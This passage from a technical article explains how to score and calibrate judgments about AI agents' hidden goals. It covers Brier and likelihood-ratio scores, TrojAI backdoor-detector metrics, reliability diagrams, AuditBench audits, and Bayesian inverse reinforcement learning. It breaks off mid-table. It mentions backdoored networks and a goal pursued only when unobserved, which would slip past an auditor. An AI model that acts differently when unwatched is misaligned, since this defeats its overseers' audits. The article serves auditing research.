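Neither score accounts for how close a wrong goal is to the right one. Suppose an assistant promotes only the brand's kettles. One attributor gives 80% to "promotes everything the brand sells", and another gives 80% to "keeps conversations short". The first understands the assistant much better, but if both give the correct goal 10% and the remaining goal 10%, their Brier scores are identical.

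For goals with a natural order, the experimenter can use a ranked score, which adds up yes/no Brier scores at each step along the scale. Suppose the candidate goals are promoting the brand's kettles, its kitchen range, or everything it sells. The yes/no questions are whether the goal is limited to kettles and whether it is limited to the kitchen range. If the goal is to promote kettles, an attributor who is certain that it is the kitchen range gets the first question wrong, for a penalty of 1. An attributor who is certain that it is everything the brand sells gets both wrong, for a penalty of 2.

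Most goals have no such order, but the experimenter can assign a distance d(j, k) to each pair of goals. The energy score of Gneiting and Raftery, turned into a penalty, suggests the formula

Σ_j p_j d(j, i) − ½ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k d(j, k).

The first sum is the average distance between the attributor's candidates and the correct goal i. The second reduces the penalty for an attributor who spreads probability over distant goals out of uncertainty. If every pair of different goals is at distance 1, the formula gives half the Brier score. If the distance between the kettle goal and the whole-brand goal is instead 0.2, and the others stay at 1, the attributor who favored the whole brand gets a penalty of 0.15, and the one who favored short conversations gets 0.66.

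Badly chosen distances can give an attributor a better expected score for lying. Suppose the list contains "serve the user", "promote the brand", and a mixed goal, "serve the user but prefer the brand when products are equally good". It may seem natural to put the mixed goal at distance 0.1 from each of the other two, and those two at distance 1 from each other. An attributor who is sure the assistant does not have the mixed goal, and thinks the other two equally likely, then expects a penalty of 0.25 for reporting this honestly, but only 0.1 for claiming to be certain of the mixed goal.

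Gneiting and Raftery state the condition that rules this out. The distance has to be a negative definite kernel, which for a list of goals means that

Σ_j Σ_k a_j a_k d(j, k) ≤ 0

for all numbers a_j that add up to zero. In the example, weights of 1 for serving the user, 1 for promoting the brand and −2 for the mixed goal make the sum 1.2, so the condition fails.

A safer method is to describe each goal by a list of numbers, such as the probability that an assistant with that goal recommends the brand in each of fifty test conversations, and to use the straight-line distance between the lists. This distance always meets the condition, but the choice of conversations still matters. A goal that the agent pursues only when nobody is watching would produce almost the same numbers as a harmless goal, and an attributor who missed it would get nearly full credit. A distance-based score should therefore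 be used alongside the Brier or log score, not in place of it.

### Scoring the evidence apart from the base rate

All the scores so far judge the final probability, which combines the evidence with a base rate. Forensic scientists have a reason to keep the two apart. An expert who compares a recorded voice with a suspect's can report how much more probable the recording is if the suspect is the speaker than if somebody else is, but the probability that the suspect is the speaker also depends on the rest of the case. The expert therefore reports a likelihood ratio, LR, and the log-likelihood-ratio cost measures how good a set of such ratios is. For the question of whether an assistant promotes the brand, the formula given in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) becomes

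C = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over promoters + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the others].

This is the log score, in bits, of an attributor who starts from even odds. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) explains that the score is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which is equivalent to having no evidence. The two groups are weighted equally, so the expected score does not depend on how many of the test agents are promoters.

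An attributor who states probabilities can be scored on likelihood ratios if the experimenter asked for a base-rate guess before showing any evidence. The likelihood ratio is the final odds divided by the initial odds. The earlier attributor wrongly guessed a base rate of one in ten and ended at 50%, which looked underconfident but gives the correct ratio of 9.

In the earlier example, 60% of promoters and 20% of other assistants mention the brand unprompted. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 3 when an assistant mentions the brand and 0.5 when it doesn't. Reporting these ratios gives a score of 0.88, where lower is better. An attributor who counts the same evidence twice reports 9 and 0.25, which raises the score to 0.97. Counting it three times gives ratios of 27 and 0.125 and a score of 1.20. That is worse than the score of 1 for ignoring the evidence, even though the ratios still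 put the assistants in the right order.

van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, describe how to separate the two kinds of error. An algorithm keeps the order of the ratios but replaces their values with the ones that best fit the known answers. The cost that remains measures discrimination, and the reduction measures miscalibration. For the clue counted twice, the cost would go back down to about 0.88, so miscalibration accounts for about 0.1. A real example comes from *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), where a representative run of the best model had a cost of 0.0225, about 30% of it due to miscalibration. In an earlier system trained on comparable glass data, the share was about 70%.

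Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed published log-likelihood-ratio costs and found no clear pattern from which a researcher could judge what a good value is. Values in speaker recognition alone ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98. They recommend comparing systems on shared public datasets. A low cost at even odds also doesn't guarantee useful results when the goal is very rare, so forensic scientists often plot the cross-entropy over a range of prior odds.

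When there are more than two goals, the experimenter has to define the alternative to each one. For example, the probability of a transcript from an assistant that does not promote the brand depends on the proportions of those assistants that serve the user and that cut conversations short. The experimenter should either fix these proportions or compare the goals in pairs.

### TrojAI's change of metric

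TrojAI, the US program on backdoored networks, scored probabilities at first but later stopped. Reese and colleagues report that its main measure was originally the cross-entropy between each detector's output, a number from 0 to 1, and the truth. The early detectors were reasonably accurate when evaluators counted any output of at least 0.5 as a "yes", but their outputs were poorly calibrated, which worsened their cross-entropy.

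The teams responded by spending a lot of time calibrating their outputs. They also learned to clip them, which means replacing values close to 0 or 1 with less extreme ones. A detector that is wrong about 5% of the models and always outputs 99.99% certainty has an average log score of 0.46. Clipping the outputs to 99% improves the score to 0.24, and clipping to 95% gives the lowest score, 0.20. This makes the detector's stated certainty match its accuracy but doesn't make it any better at finding backdoors.

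The evaluators eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher output than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a detector that can't separate the two kinds of model and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. Reese and colleagues say they wanted to measure how well a detector distinguished them without penalizing poor calibration. Before the change, the leaderboard had shown ROC-AUC and the Brier score as lower-priority measures.

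This was a reasonable choice for a program that aimed to invent detection methods. Teams no longer gained anything by adjusting the scale of their outputs, and a single confident error could not ruin a good result. The change also suited later rounds, in which teams received few training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because two models are too few to estimate how often a stated 90% is correct.

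The drawback was that the main measure no longer depended on the values of the probabilities, only on their order. Dividing every output by ten leaves the ROC-AUC unchanged, so a detector could give 9% for a model that almost certainly had a backdoor without lowering its score. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures for a detector that looks for backdoors in a network's weights, along with the best competing results on the leaderboard.

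| TrojAI round | Their ROC-AUC | Their cross-entropy | Best rival's ROC-AUC | Best rival's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

In round 10, the ROC-AUC was the same to two decimals, but the cross-entropy differed considerably. In round 15, the two measures ranked the competitors in opposite orders. The detector in round 16 ranked a backdoored model above a clean one 89% of the time, but its cross-entropy was no better than 0.69, the score for answering 50% every time.

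Round 13 was harder because the test models had different triggers from the training models. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.52 and its cross-entropy was 1.14. The ROC-AUC shows that the detector had almost no useful information, but only the cross-entropy shows that it was confident anyway. Someone deciding whether to deploy a single network would need to know about that misplaced confidence, since they have one output to act on and no set of models to rank.

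TrojAI could have kept both kinds of information by splitting the cross-entropy into two parts, as forensic scientists do. The evaluators would have ranked the teams by the part that remains after the best order-preserving correction and published the other part, the miscalibration, next to it. Teams could not have improved their rank by rescaling their outputs. Because the correction uses the test answers, it makes detectors look better than they are when there are few models, so the evaluators would have needed a reasonably large test set.

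## Drawing reliability diagrams from a small number of agents

The miscalibration part of a score can be the same for an attributor who exaggerates and one who is too cautious. A reliability diagram shows which mistake the attributor makes. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the attributions into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. In each bin, calculate the average stated probability and the share of attributions that are true.
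3. Plot one point per bin, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.
4. Add a band that shows how far the points could stray by chance, and a bar chart of the number of attributions in each bin.

An overconfident attributor's points form a line flatter than the diagonal. Ruth's line, for example, has one point below the diagonal on the right (90% stated, 80% observed) and one above it on the left (10% stated, 20% observed). An underconfident attributor's line is steeper. If all the points lie on the same side of the diagonal, the attributor's probabilities are consistently too high or too low. For example, someone who overestimates how common brand promoters are will have points below the diagonal at every probability.

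With few cases, the shape of a reliability diagram can depend on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. For one type of forecast, using 9, 10 or 11 equally wide bins produced drastically different diagrams. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 25%, which they attribute to a bin with too few forecasts. An experimenter with 86 shopping assistants would face the same problem.

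### How many attributions a point needs

Suppose an attributor gives ten assistants an 80% chance of being promoters, and six of them are. The attributor may be overconfident or just unlucky. The Wilson interval gives the range of true frequencies that are reasonably compatible with an observed share f of n cases:

[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For six out of ten, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83. It includes 0.80, so the result doesn't rule out perfect calibration. It also includes 0.35, so the attributor could be hopelessly overconfident. For 60 out of 100, the interval is 0.50 to 0.69, and the experimenter can reject calibration at 80%.

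The number of attributions needed to detect a calibration error rises steeply as the error gets smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting that attributions given a probability of 80% are true only 60% of the time, an experimenter needs about 36 such attributions. If they are true 70% of the time, the experimenter needs about 140, and if they are true 75% of the time, about 530. These figures are for one point on the diagram, and a diagram with ten points needs that many attributions at each.

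A consistency band around the diagonal applies the same reasoning to the whole diagram. To draw it, the experimenter assumes that the attributor is calibrated and simulates the answers, so that an attribution made at 80% comes out true with probability 0.8. The experimenter redraws the diagram for a thousand simulated sets of answers and shades the range that contains the middle 90% of the results at each probability. A real point outside the band is evidence of miscalibration, but one point in ten will fall outside a 90% band by chance, so a single stray point is only weak evidence. A confidence band instead surrounds the observed curve and shows where the attributor's true curve could plausibly lie.

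### Expected calibration error

Many papers reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). With N attributions in total, and n_k in bin k with an average stated probability of P_k and an observed frequency of f_k,

ECE = Σ (n_k/N)|P_k − f_k|.

Ruth's two points are each 0.1 from the diagonal, so her ECE is 0.1.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an attributor gives fifty assistants a 62% probability of being promoters, and 36 of them are. It gives another fifty a 68% probability, and 29 of them are. A single bin from 60% to 70% has an average stated probability of 65% and an observed frequency of 65%, so the ECE is zero. If the experimenter splits that bin at 65%, the stated probability and observed frequency differ by 10 percentage points in each half, and the ECE is 0.1.

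Narrower bins prevent this kind of cancellation but contain fewer cases, so chance deviations are larger and raise the ECE. These deviations add up instead of averaging out because the formula counts a gap in either direction as an error. If a perfectly calibrated attributor makes ten attributions at 80%, the observed frequency will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 points for a hundred attributions.

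Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* with a simulated image classifier built to be perfectly calibrated. With 200 cases in 15 equally wide bins, a squared version of the ECE was consistently large. The bias was smaller when every bin held the same number of cases. For realistic classifiers, it was smaller still when they used as many of these equal-count bins as they could while the observed frequencies kept rising from one bin to the next.

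Another remedy is to subtract the part of the gap that chance would produce. For squared gaps, this means replacing (P_k − f_k)² with

(P_k − f_k)² − f_k(1 − f_k)/(n_k − 1).

Ruth's squared gap falls from 0.01 to about 0.007 in each group, so the gap itself is about 0.08 instead of 0.1. In the experiments in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), this type of correction made the most difference with many bins or few cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often. It also notes that the corrected value can be slightly negative, which an experimenter should read as no detectable error.

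Removing the bias does not make a small test more informative, and AuditBench has only 56 models. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, tests for miscalibration with fewer than 500 cases could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points required more than 10,000 cases.

### A curve without chosen bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues assume only that attributions made at a higher probability are true at least as often as those made at a lower one, which lets them avoid choosing bins. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm then finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down.

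Suppose an attributor gives eight assistants probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of being promoters. The assistants at 30%, 60%, 80% and 90% are promoters, so the answers in order of stated probability are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wherever the sequence goes down, the algorithm replaces the values there with their average. The values at 30% and 40% both become 0.5, as do those at 60% and 70%. The sequence is now 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never goes down, so the algorithm stops. The flat stretches serve as bins whose number and width are determined by the data. With only eight assistants, the curve is crude and a consistency band would be very wide.

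In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, this curve was closer to the truth than binned diagrams at every sample size. They provide free software that draws it with either kind of band. One set of the rain forecasts shows what such a curve can reveal. These forecasts came from the European weather center's ensemble of 52 simulations, and the stated probability was the share of simulations with rain. When 21 to 42 simulations predicted rain, or roughly 40% to 81%, it rained 48% of the time. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always stating the base rate. Miscalibration accounted for 0.066 of the forecasts' score, so they contained useful information that the stated probabilities obscured.

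Assuming that the curve never falls can hide a fault. If an attributor were right more often at 60% than at 90%, a binned diagram might show a dip, but this curve would be flat there. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) therefore treats flat stretches as a sign of unreliable probabilities. In a small test, flat stretches may also be due to chance, as in the example with eight assistants.

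### Slope and intercept

A stronger assumption makes it possible to learn something from fewer agents. Instead of letting the curve take any rising shape, the experimenter fits a straight line on the scale of log-odds:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = a + b ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the stated probability and f the frequency with which attributions at p are true. Any statistics program can estimate a and b by logistic regression on the individual attributions, without bins. A calibrated attributor has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1.

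A slope below 1 means overconfidence. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, the true odds are the square root of the stated odds, so attributions made at 90%, or 9 to 1, are true at odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. An attributor who starts from even odds and counts all the evidence twice makes this error. A nonzero intercept means the probabilities are shifted. The earlier attributor who guessed a base rate of one in ten instead of one in two has a slope of 1 and an intercept of ln 9, or about 2.2. The slope and intercept can therefore help distinguish errors in weighing the evidence from errors in the assumed base rate.

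Ruth's stated odds of 9 to 1 correspond to true odds of 4 to 1, so her slope is ln 4/ln 9, or 0.63. The slope's 95% interval is about 0.41 to 0.85, well below 1. The interval around her point at 90% is 0.67 to 0.89, which barely excludes 0.90. The slope gives a clearer result because it uses all 100 attributions.

The slope is harder to estimate when the probabilities are all close to 50%. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated scores of 71% for cases that were true 65% of the time and 29% for cases that were true 35% of the time, a slope of 0.7. A test that compared the scores with the answers detected the error in 17% of runs with 100 labels, 68% with 500, and nearly all runs with 2,000. Ruth's slope is only slightly lower, but her probabilities of 10% and 90% are much further apart, so 100 attributions are enough.

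A straight line can't show that an attributor is calibrated below 50% and overconfident above it, so the experimenter should still look at the diagram. As with the log score, the experimenter has to replace stated probabilities of 0% and 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. In a very small test, every attribution above a certain probability may be true and every one below it false. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, and the experimenter can conclude only that the attributor discriminated well between true and false attributions.

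### Several goals at once

When the attributor spreads probability over a list of goals, there is more than one kind of calibration to plot. The simplest is top-choice calibration, which uses only the goal with the highest probability and whether it was correct. Roelofs and colleagues reduce image classification to a yes/no problem in this way. Per-goal calibration requires a separate diagram for each goal. Joint calibration applies to the whole list. Among assistants given 70% for serving the user, 20% for promoting the brand and 10% for keeping conversations short, it requires the goals to occur in those proportions.

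An attributor can be well calibrated on its top choice but miscalibrated on the other goals. Suppose it gives each of 100 assistants 70% for U, 20% for B and 10% for S, and that 70 of them serve the user, 10 promote the brand and 20 keep conversations short. The top choice is right 70% of the time, which matches the stated probability. But a shop that wants to remove brand promoters would expect 20 and find only 10, so it needs the diagram for B.

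*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a paper on medical predictions, splits its measure of calibration error into one term per class, which can show which goal is responsible for the error. But every per-goal diagram can look perfect even when the joint probabilities are wrong. Suppose there is a fourth goal, selling high-margin products (M), and the attributor examines two sets of 100 assistants.

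| | U | B | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated for the first set | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| True in the first set | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Stated for the second set | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| True in the second set | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% |

Across both sets, 40% of the assistants given a 40% probability of U serve the user, and 40% of those given a 40% probability of B promote the brand. The probabilities for S and M are also exactly right. But among the assistants given a nonzero probability of S, three times as many serve the user as promote the brand, although the attributor rated these two goals equally likely.

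A direct test of joint calibration is rarely practical. If an attributor uses multiples of 10%, there are 66 ways to divide the probability among three goals and more than a million ways to divide it among 14. The experimenter can instead test top-choice calibration first, then draw diagrams for the goals that matter most. Putting every probability for every goal in one diagram would give 784 points for 56 models and 14 behaviors. But if each model has only one behavior, knowing that one attribution is true makes the other 13 false, so the diagram contains evidence from only 56 models. Most of the probabilities will also be close to zero, where large errors are impossible unless the goal is common, so the ECE will be small even for a poor attributor.

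### Agents that resemble one another

The calculations so far treat every agent as independent, but agents with the same goal are often similarly easy or difficult to identify. AuditBench has four versions of each of its 14 behaviors. With only ordinary chat tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified withholding information that might harm animals in 60 of 64 audits (16 for each version), but deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

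Suppose the gap between the stated probability and the truth has a correlation ρ between any two versions of the same behavior. With m versions of each, N agents provide about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 56 models are worth 56/2.5, or about 22. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true correlation would be lower for an attributor who recognized the difficult behaviors and stated lower probabilities for them. Building more versions of the same behaviors would help very little. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 14/0.5 = 28 independent agents, whereas 56 models with 56 different behaviors would be worth 56. An experimenter with a fixed budget should therefore implant more goals and build fewer versions of each.

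To take the resemblance into account, the experimenter can resample whole behaviors instead of single models:

1. Draw 14 behaviors at random from the 14, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the models with each behavior drawn, along with all their audits, as many times as the behavior was drawn.
3. Recalculate the observed frequency, slope or curve.
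4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose an attributor gives its top choice 80% for each of 56 models, which comprise four versions for each of 14 behaviors, and is right about 38 of them, or 68%. It is right about all four versions for six behaviors, three versions for three behaviors, two versions for two behaviors, one version for one behavior, and no versions for the other two. An interval that treats the models as independent runs from 55% to 79%, which appears to rule out calibration. Resampling by behavior gives an interval of about 48% to 86%, which includes 80% and is therefore consistent with calibration.

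With only 14 behaviors, this resampling method tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow. As a simple check, the experimenter can calculate the share of correct attributions for each behavior and apply an ordinary t-interval to the 14 shares, which here gives 0.46 to 0.89. The bands of Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that cases are independent or at least interchangeable, so for a set like AuditBench the experimenter should use a band from the resampling instead.

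Repeated audits of the same model add no new agents, so they must not count as separate cases. For each set of tools, AuditBench has 16 audits of each of 56 models, or 896 in total. Treating these as independent would make an interval only a quarter as wide as one for 56 independent models. Dey and colleagues faced the same problem because they had several answers to each prompt. They averaged the errors within each prompt and then compared only different prompts. In a simulation with eight answers per prompt that usually shared the same outcome, this test wrongly rejected a calibrated score in 5% of runs, as intended. They also show that a test can reject calibrated scores too often if it treats each answer as a separate case.

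### Errors that cancel between groups

The attributor who said 0.7 for both kitchenware and electronics assistants was wrong about each group, but a diagram that pools the two would look perfect. The same could easily happen with AuditBench. Averaged across tools, the investigator of Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the models trained on documents without KTO, but in only 22.2% of audits of the models trained on demonstrations with KTO. Suppose it had missed this difference and put its chance of success at 37% every time. With equal numbers of both kinds of model, it would have succeeded about 37% of the time overall, so its point would lie on the diagonal and the pooled ECE would be close to zero. But 37% would be 14 points too low for the first group and 15 points too high for the second, so an average of the errors calculated separately in each group would be about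 0.15.

Dey and colleagues measured how many labels it takes to detect such errors. In their simulation, the score was 35% or 65%, and each case belonged to one of two equally common groups. They raised the true frequency in one group and lowered it by the same amount in the other, so that the score stayed calibrated overall. They then ran one test that used the score and the group and another that used only the score. The table shows how often each test found an error in 2,000 runs.

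| Labels | Errors of 5 points, with groups | Errors of 10 points, with groups | Errors of 20 points, with groups | Errors of 5 points, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 36% | 95% | 5% |
| 500 | 44% | 97% | 100% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The score-only test reported miscalibration about as often as it would for a perfectly calibrated score, and more labels did not help. Even when the groups were known, tests with 100 labels usually missed errors of 10 points. Testing one specific comparison helped. A narrower test, which checked only whether one group had higher frequencies than the other across both scores, detected errors of 5 points in 19%, 65% and almost 100% of runs. The groups were known in these simulations, and finding the relevant groups in real data would require still more labels.

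To check calibration by group, the experimenter draws a separate diagram, or fits a separate slope and intercept, for each training method or kind of agent. Because every AuditBench behavior occurs with every training method, the experimenter can also compare the errors for two methods within the same behavior. Differences in difficulty between behaviors then don't affect the comparison, so the same number of models provides more information. With very few agents per group, it may be worth reporting only the average stated probability and the observed frequency.

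The groups must not depend on the true goal. Among assistants that promote the brand, every attribution of that goal is true, so even a perfectly calibrated attributor who gave it an average probability of 80% would appear underconfident. Among the other assistants, the same attributor would appear overconfident. Assistants can be grouped by training method if the experimenter assigned the method independently of the goal.

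The experimenter should also choose the groups before seeing the results. If the experimenter runs 20 independent group checks on a calibrated attributor, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of checks keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, though each check then needs more agents to detect a real error.

Some groups are hard to anticipate, so Dey and colleagues also searched for them automatically in language models' answers to mathematics problems, using one set of prompts to find suspicious groups and another to test them. One group contained 510 answers from the test data with an average confidence of 92%, but only 1% were correct. Nearly all of them were cut off at a limit of 1,024 tokens before the model reached its final answer. An attributor could make a similar mistake with shopping assistants whose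 transcripts break off before the recommendation. An experimenter who searches for such groups should reserve some agents for confirming them, with behaviors that did not appear in the search.

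## Checking Bayesian inference of goals by simulation

Some attributors are programs that calculate a probability for every candidate goal from an agent's recorded behavior. Such a program can process thousands of agents, so the experimenter can test it on simulated agents, which take very little compute, before using up any of the test set.

Many of these programs use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before it has seen any behavior. For each reward function, it works out Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It then assumes that the agent chooses a with probability

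exp(bQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(bQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Better actions are exponentially more likely, at a rate set by the rationality coefficient b. If one of two actions is worth a point more than the other, the agent takes it 73% of the time when b is 1 and 88% of the time when b is 2. When b is 0, the agent acts at random. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded actions gives the likelihood of the behavior under that reward function, and multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior, the program's final distribution. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this likelihood to Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and describe b as the program's confidence that the agent acts optimally.

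The formula is only one description of how agents choose. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists others, including an agent that acts rationally apart from rare slips and various models of irrational behavior. Each leads to a different posterior from the same recording. The posterior is also usually too complicated to calculate exactly, so the program has to approximate it. The program's probabilities can therefore be wrong because the approximation is poor or because real agents don't choose as it assumes.

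### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a test of the approximation. Suppose a program estimates how many dollars of value to the user a shopping assistant will sacrifice to sell the favored brand. The experimenter does the following:

1. Draw an amount at random from the program's prior, say $4.
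2. Simulate an assistant that values a sale of the brand at $4 and chooses by the formula above, with the program's own value of b.
3. Record its behavior in, say, twenty conversations.
4. Run the program on the recording and draw 99 amounts at random from the posterior it computes.
5. Count how many of the 99 are below $4. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank of the true value.
6. Repeat everything 1,000 times, with a new amount each time, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

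If the program computes the posterior correctly, the histogram should be flat, because the true amount and the 99 draws then come from the same distribution given the recorded behavior. The true amount is therefore equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions.

A single run can't show whether a program computes its intervals correctly. A correct 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, and a bug that makes every interval far too wide would produce almost no misses. Talts and colleagues therefore repeat the test with many true values drawn from the whole prior, which also tests the program on unusual values it may handle badly.

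Some unevenness is due to chance. With 1,000 runs and the 100 ranks paired into 50 bins, each bin should contain about 20 runs, and 99% of bins should contain between 10 and 32. Talts and colleagues found that about 20 runs per bin is a good compromise between detail and noise.

The shape of the histogram shows what is wrong. If the program is overconfident, its draws are too close together, the true value often falls outside them, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the draws are consistently too low, the true value tends to rank high, so the histogram rises to the right. Spikes at the two ends can also appear because many programs explore the posterior in small steps, which leaves neighboring draws too similar. The experimenter can prevent this by keeping, for example, only every tenth draw.

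A flat histogram does not prove that the program works. A program that ignores the behavior and always returns its prior also produces one, because the true amount is drawn from the same prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show how to detect this by ranking a quantity that depends on both the data and the unknown value, usually the likelihood. For the shopping assistant, the experimenter would calculate how probable the twenty conversations are under the true amount and under each of the 99 draws, then rank the first probability among the others. If the program had ignored the conversations, they would usually be more probable under the true amount than under most of the draws, so the true amount would rank too high.

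In their experiments, the test needed only a handful of simulations to expose a program that ignored all the data. About 20 were enough when the program ignored one of three data points. When it ignored one of twenty, the likelihood of all the data together revealed little even after 1,000 simulations. A bug that makes a program skip one conversation in twenty could therefore go undetected, although it would do little harm.

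### A finite list of goals

When the program chooses from a list of goals, the experimenter draws a goal from the prior, simulates an agent with that goal, has the program compute the probability of every goal, and repeats. The average probability the program gives each goal over many simulations should equal that goal's prior probability. If 30% of the simulated assistants promote the brand, the program should give brand promotion 30% on average. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) describes this check for programs that compare statistical hypotheses.

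The check is easy to run but easy to pass. A program that always returns the prior passes, and so does one that assigns too much probability to a goal in some cases and too much to its rivals in an equal number of others. Modrák and colleagues point out that many papers mistake this check for simulation-based calibration. The ranking method also works for a list of goals once the experimenter numbers them. Many of the 99 draws will match the true goal, so the experimenter picks its rank at random from the tied positions. A reliability diagram of the simulated cases is easier to read, and it can have thousands of cases in every bin because the simulations take little compute.

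An example from psychology shows why the average is not enough. In *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, Schad and Modrák (2024) tested popular software that computes the probability that an experimental effect exists. The software has to average the likelihood over every possible size of the effect, just as a program that infers goals would have to average over every possible strength of a preference for the brand. They simulated 200 experiments for each of several effects and compared the average probability with the prior.

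In the most complex design, the software warned that its estimate might be unusually variable in 222 of 600 simulations. In those cases, there was slight evidence that the average for one of the three effects was unbiased, but the reliability diagrams showed fairly clear miscalibration for all three. In the simulations without a warning, the probabilities were largely accurate, although the results for one effect were unclear. Schad and Modrák conclude that nobody should trust a result that comes with the warning.

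They could examine those cases separately because the warning depended only on the data, not on which hypothesis was true. An experimenter can do the same with any sign that a goal-inference program is working poorly, such as failing to settle on a stable answer.

### Coverage in simulated gridworlds

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared three programs of this kind on agents whose rewards they knew. They generated 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, each with its own reward, and simulated an agent that followed the exponential choice rule with b = 2. The programs received five paths of five steps each and had to produce a 90% interval for the reward of every square, as well as intervals for the probability that the agent would take each action.

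| Program | True rewards inside the 90% interval | True action probabilities inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% |

ValueWalk, the method from the 2024 paper, draws samples from the posterior. It is accurate but slow, so Bajgar and colleagues used it as the standard for judging the other two methods. QVIRL, their new method, fits a simpler distribution to the posterior but matched ValueWalk's calibration. AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method, was badly overconfident. Its intervals should have missed one reward in ten but missed nearly half.

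Bajgar and colleagues trace the problem to a shortcut in AVRIL, which ties its distribution over rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values. This leaves out all the rewards that would fit the behavior under other Q-values. A setting controls how tightly the two are tied. If they are tied too loosely, AVRIL returns something close to its prior, and if they are tied too tightly, the distribution shrinks toward a single reward. The researchers had already chosen the setting that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on separate gridworlds, so careless tuning does not explain its 52%.

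An experimenter may care more about what would happen if someone relied on an inferred reward than about the reward itself. A robot that learns a task by watching a person can use its posterior to estimate how badly it might perform. In the method described in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot draws many reward functions from the posterior, calculates how much its planned behavior would lose under each one, and takes a high percentile of the losses as an upper bound. In a simulation with a known reward, the experimenter can check these bounds directly, since a 95% bound should hold in at least 95% of cases. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a robot's bounds were accurate when compared with its true loss. Checking loss bounds also avoids penalizing a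 program for failing to distinguish reward functions that lead to identical behavior.

### When the assumed rationality is wrong

The gridworld agents chose their actions by the same kind of rule that the programs assume. A small example shows what happens when agents use a different kind of rule.

Suppose a simulated robot in a long corridor is trying to reach either A, at one end, or B, at the other. The two goals are equally likely. Each step is independent of the others, and a step toward the robot's goal is worth one point more than a step away from it. Under the exponential rule, the odds of a step toward the goal are eᵇ to 1. Each step toward A therefore multiplies the odds of A by eᵇ, and each step toward B divides them by the same number, so

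log-odds of A = b × (steps toward A − steps toward B).

Now suppose the program assumes that b is 2, but the robots have b = 1. If a robot has taken three more steps toward A than toward B, the program calculates log-odds of 6 and reports a probability of 99.8%. The correct values are 3 and 95.3%. The program doubles the log-odds in every case, so its calibration slope is 0.5. The following table shows the results for robots that take five steps.

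| Lead of one direction over the other | Share of robots | Stated probability of the leading goal | How often it is the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
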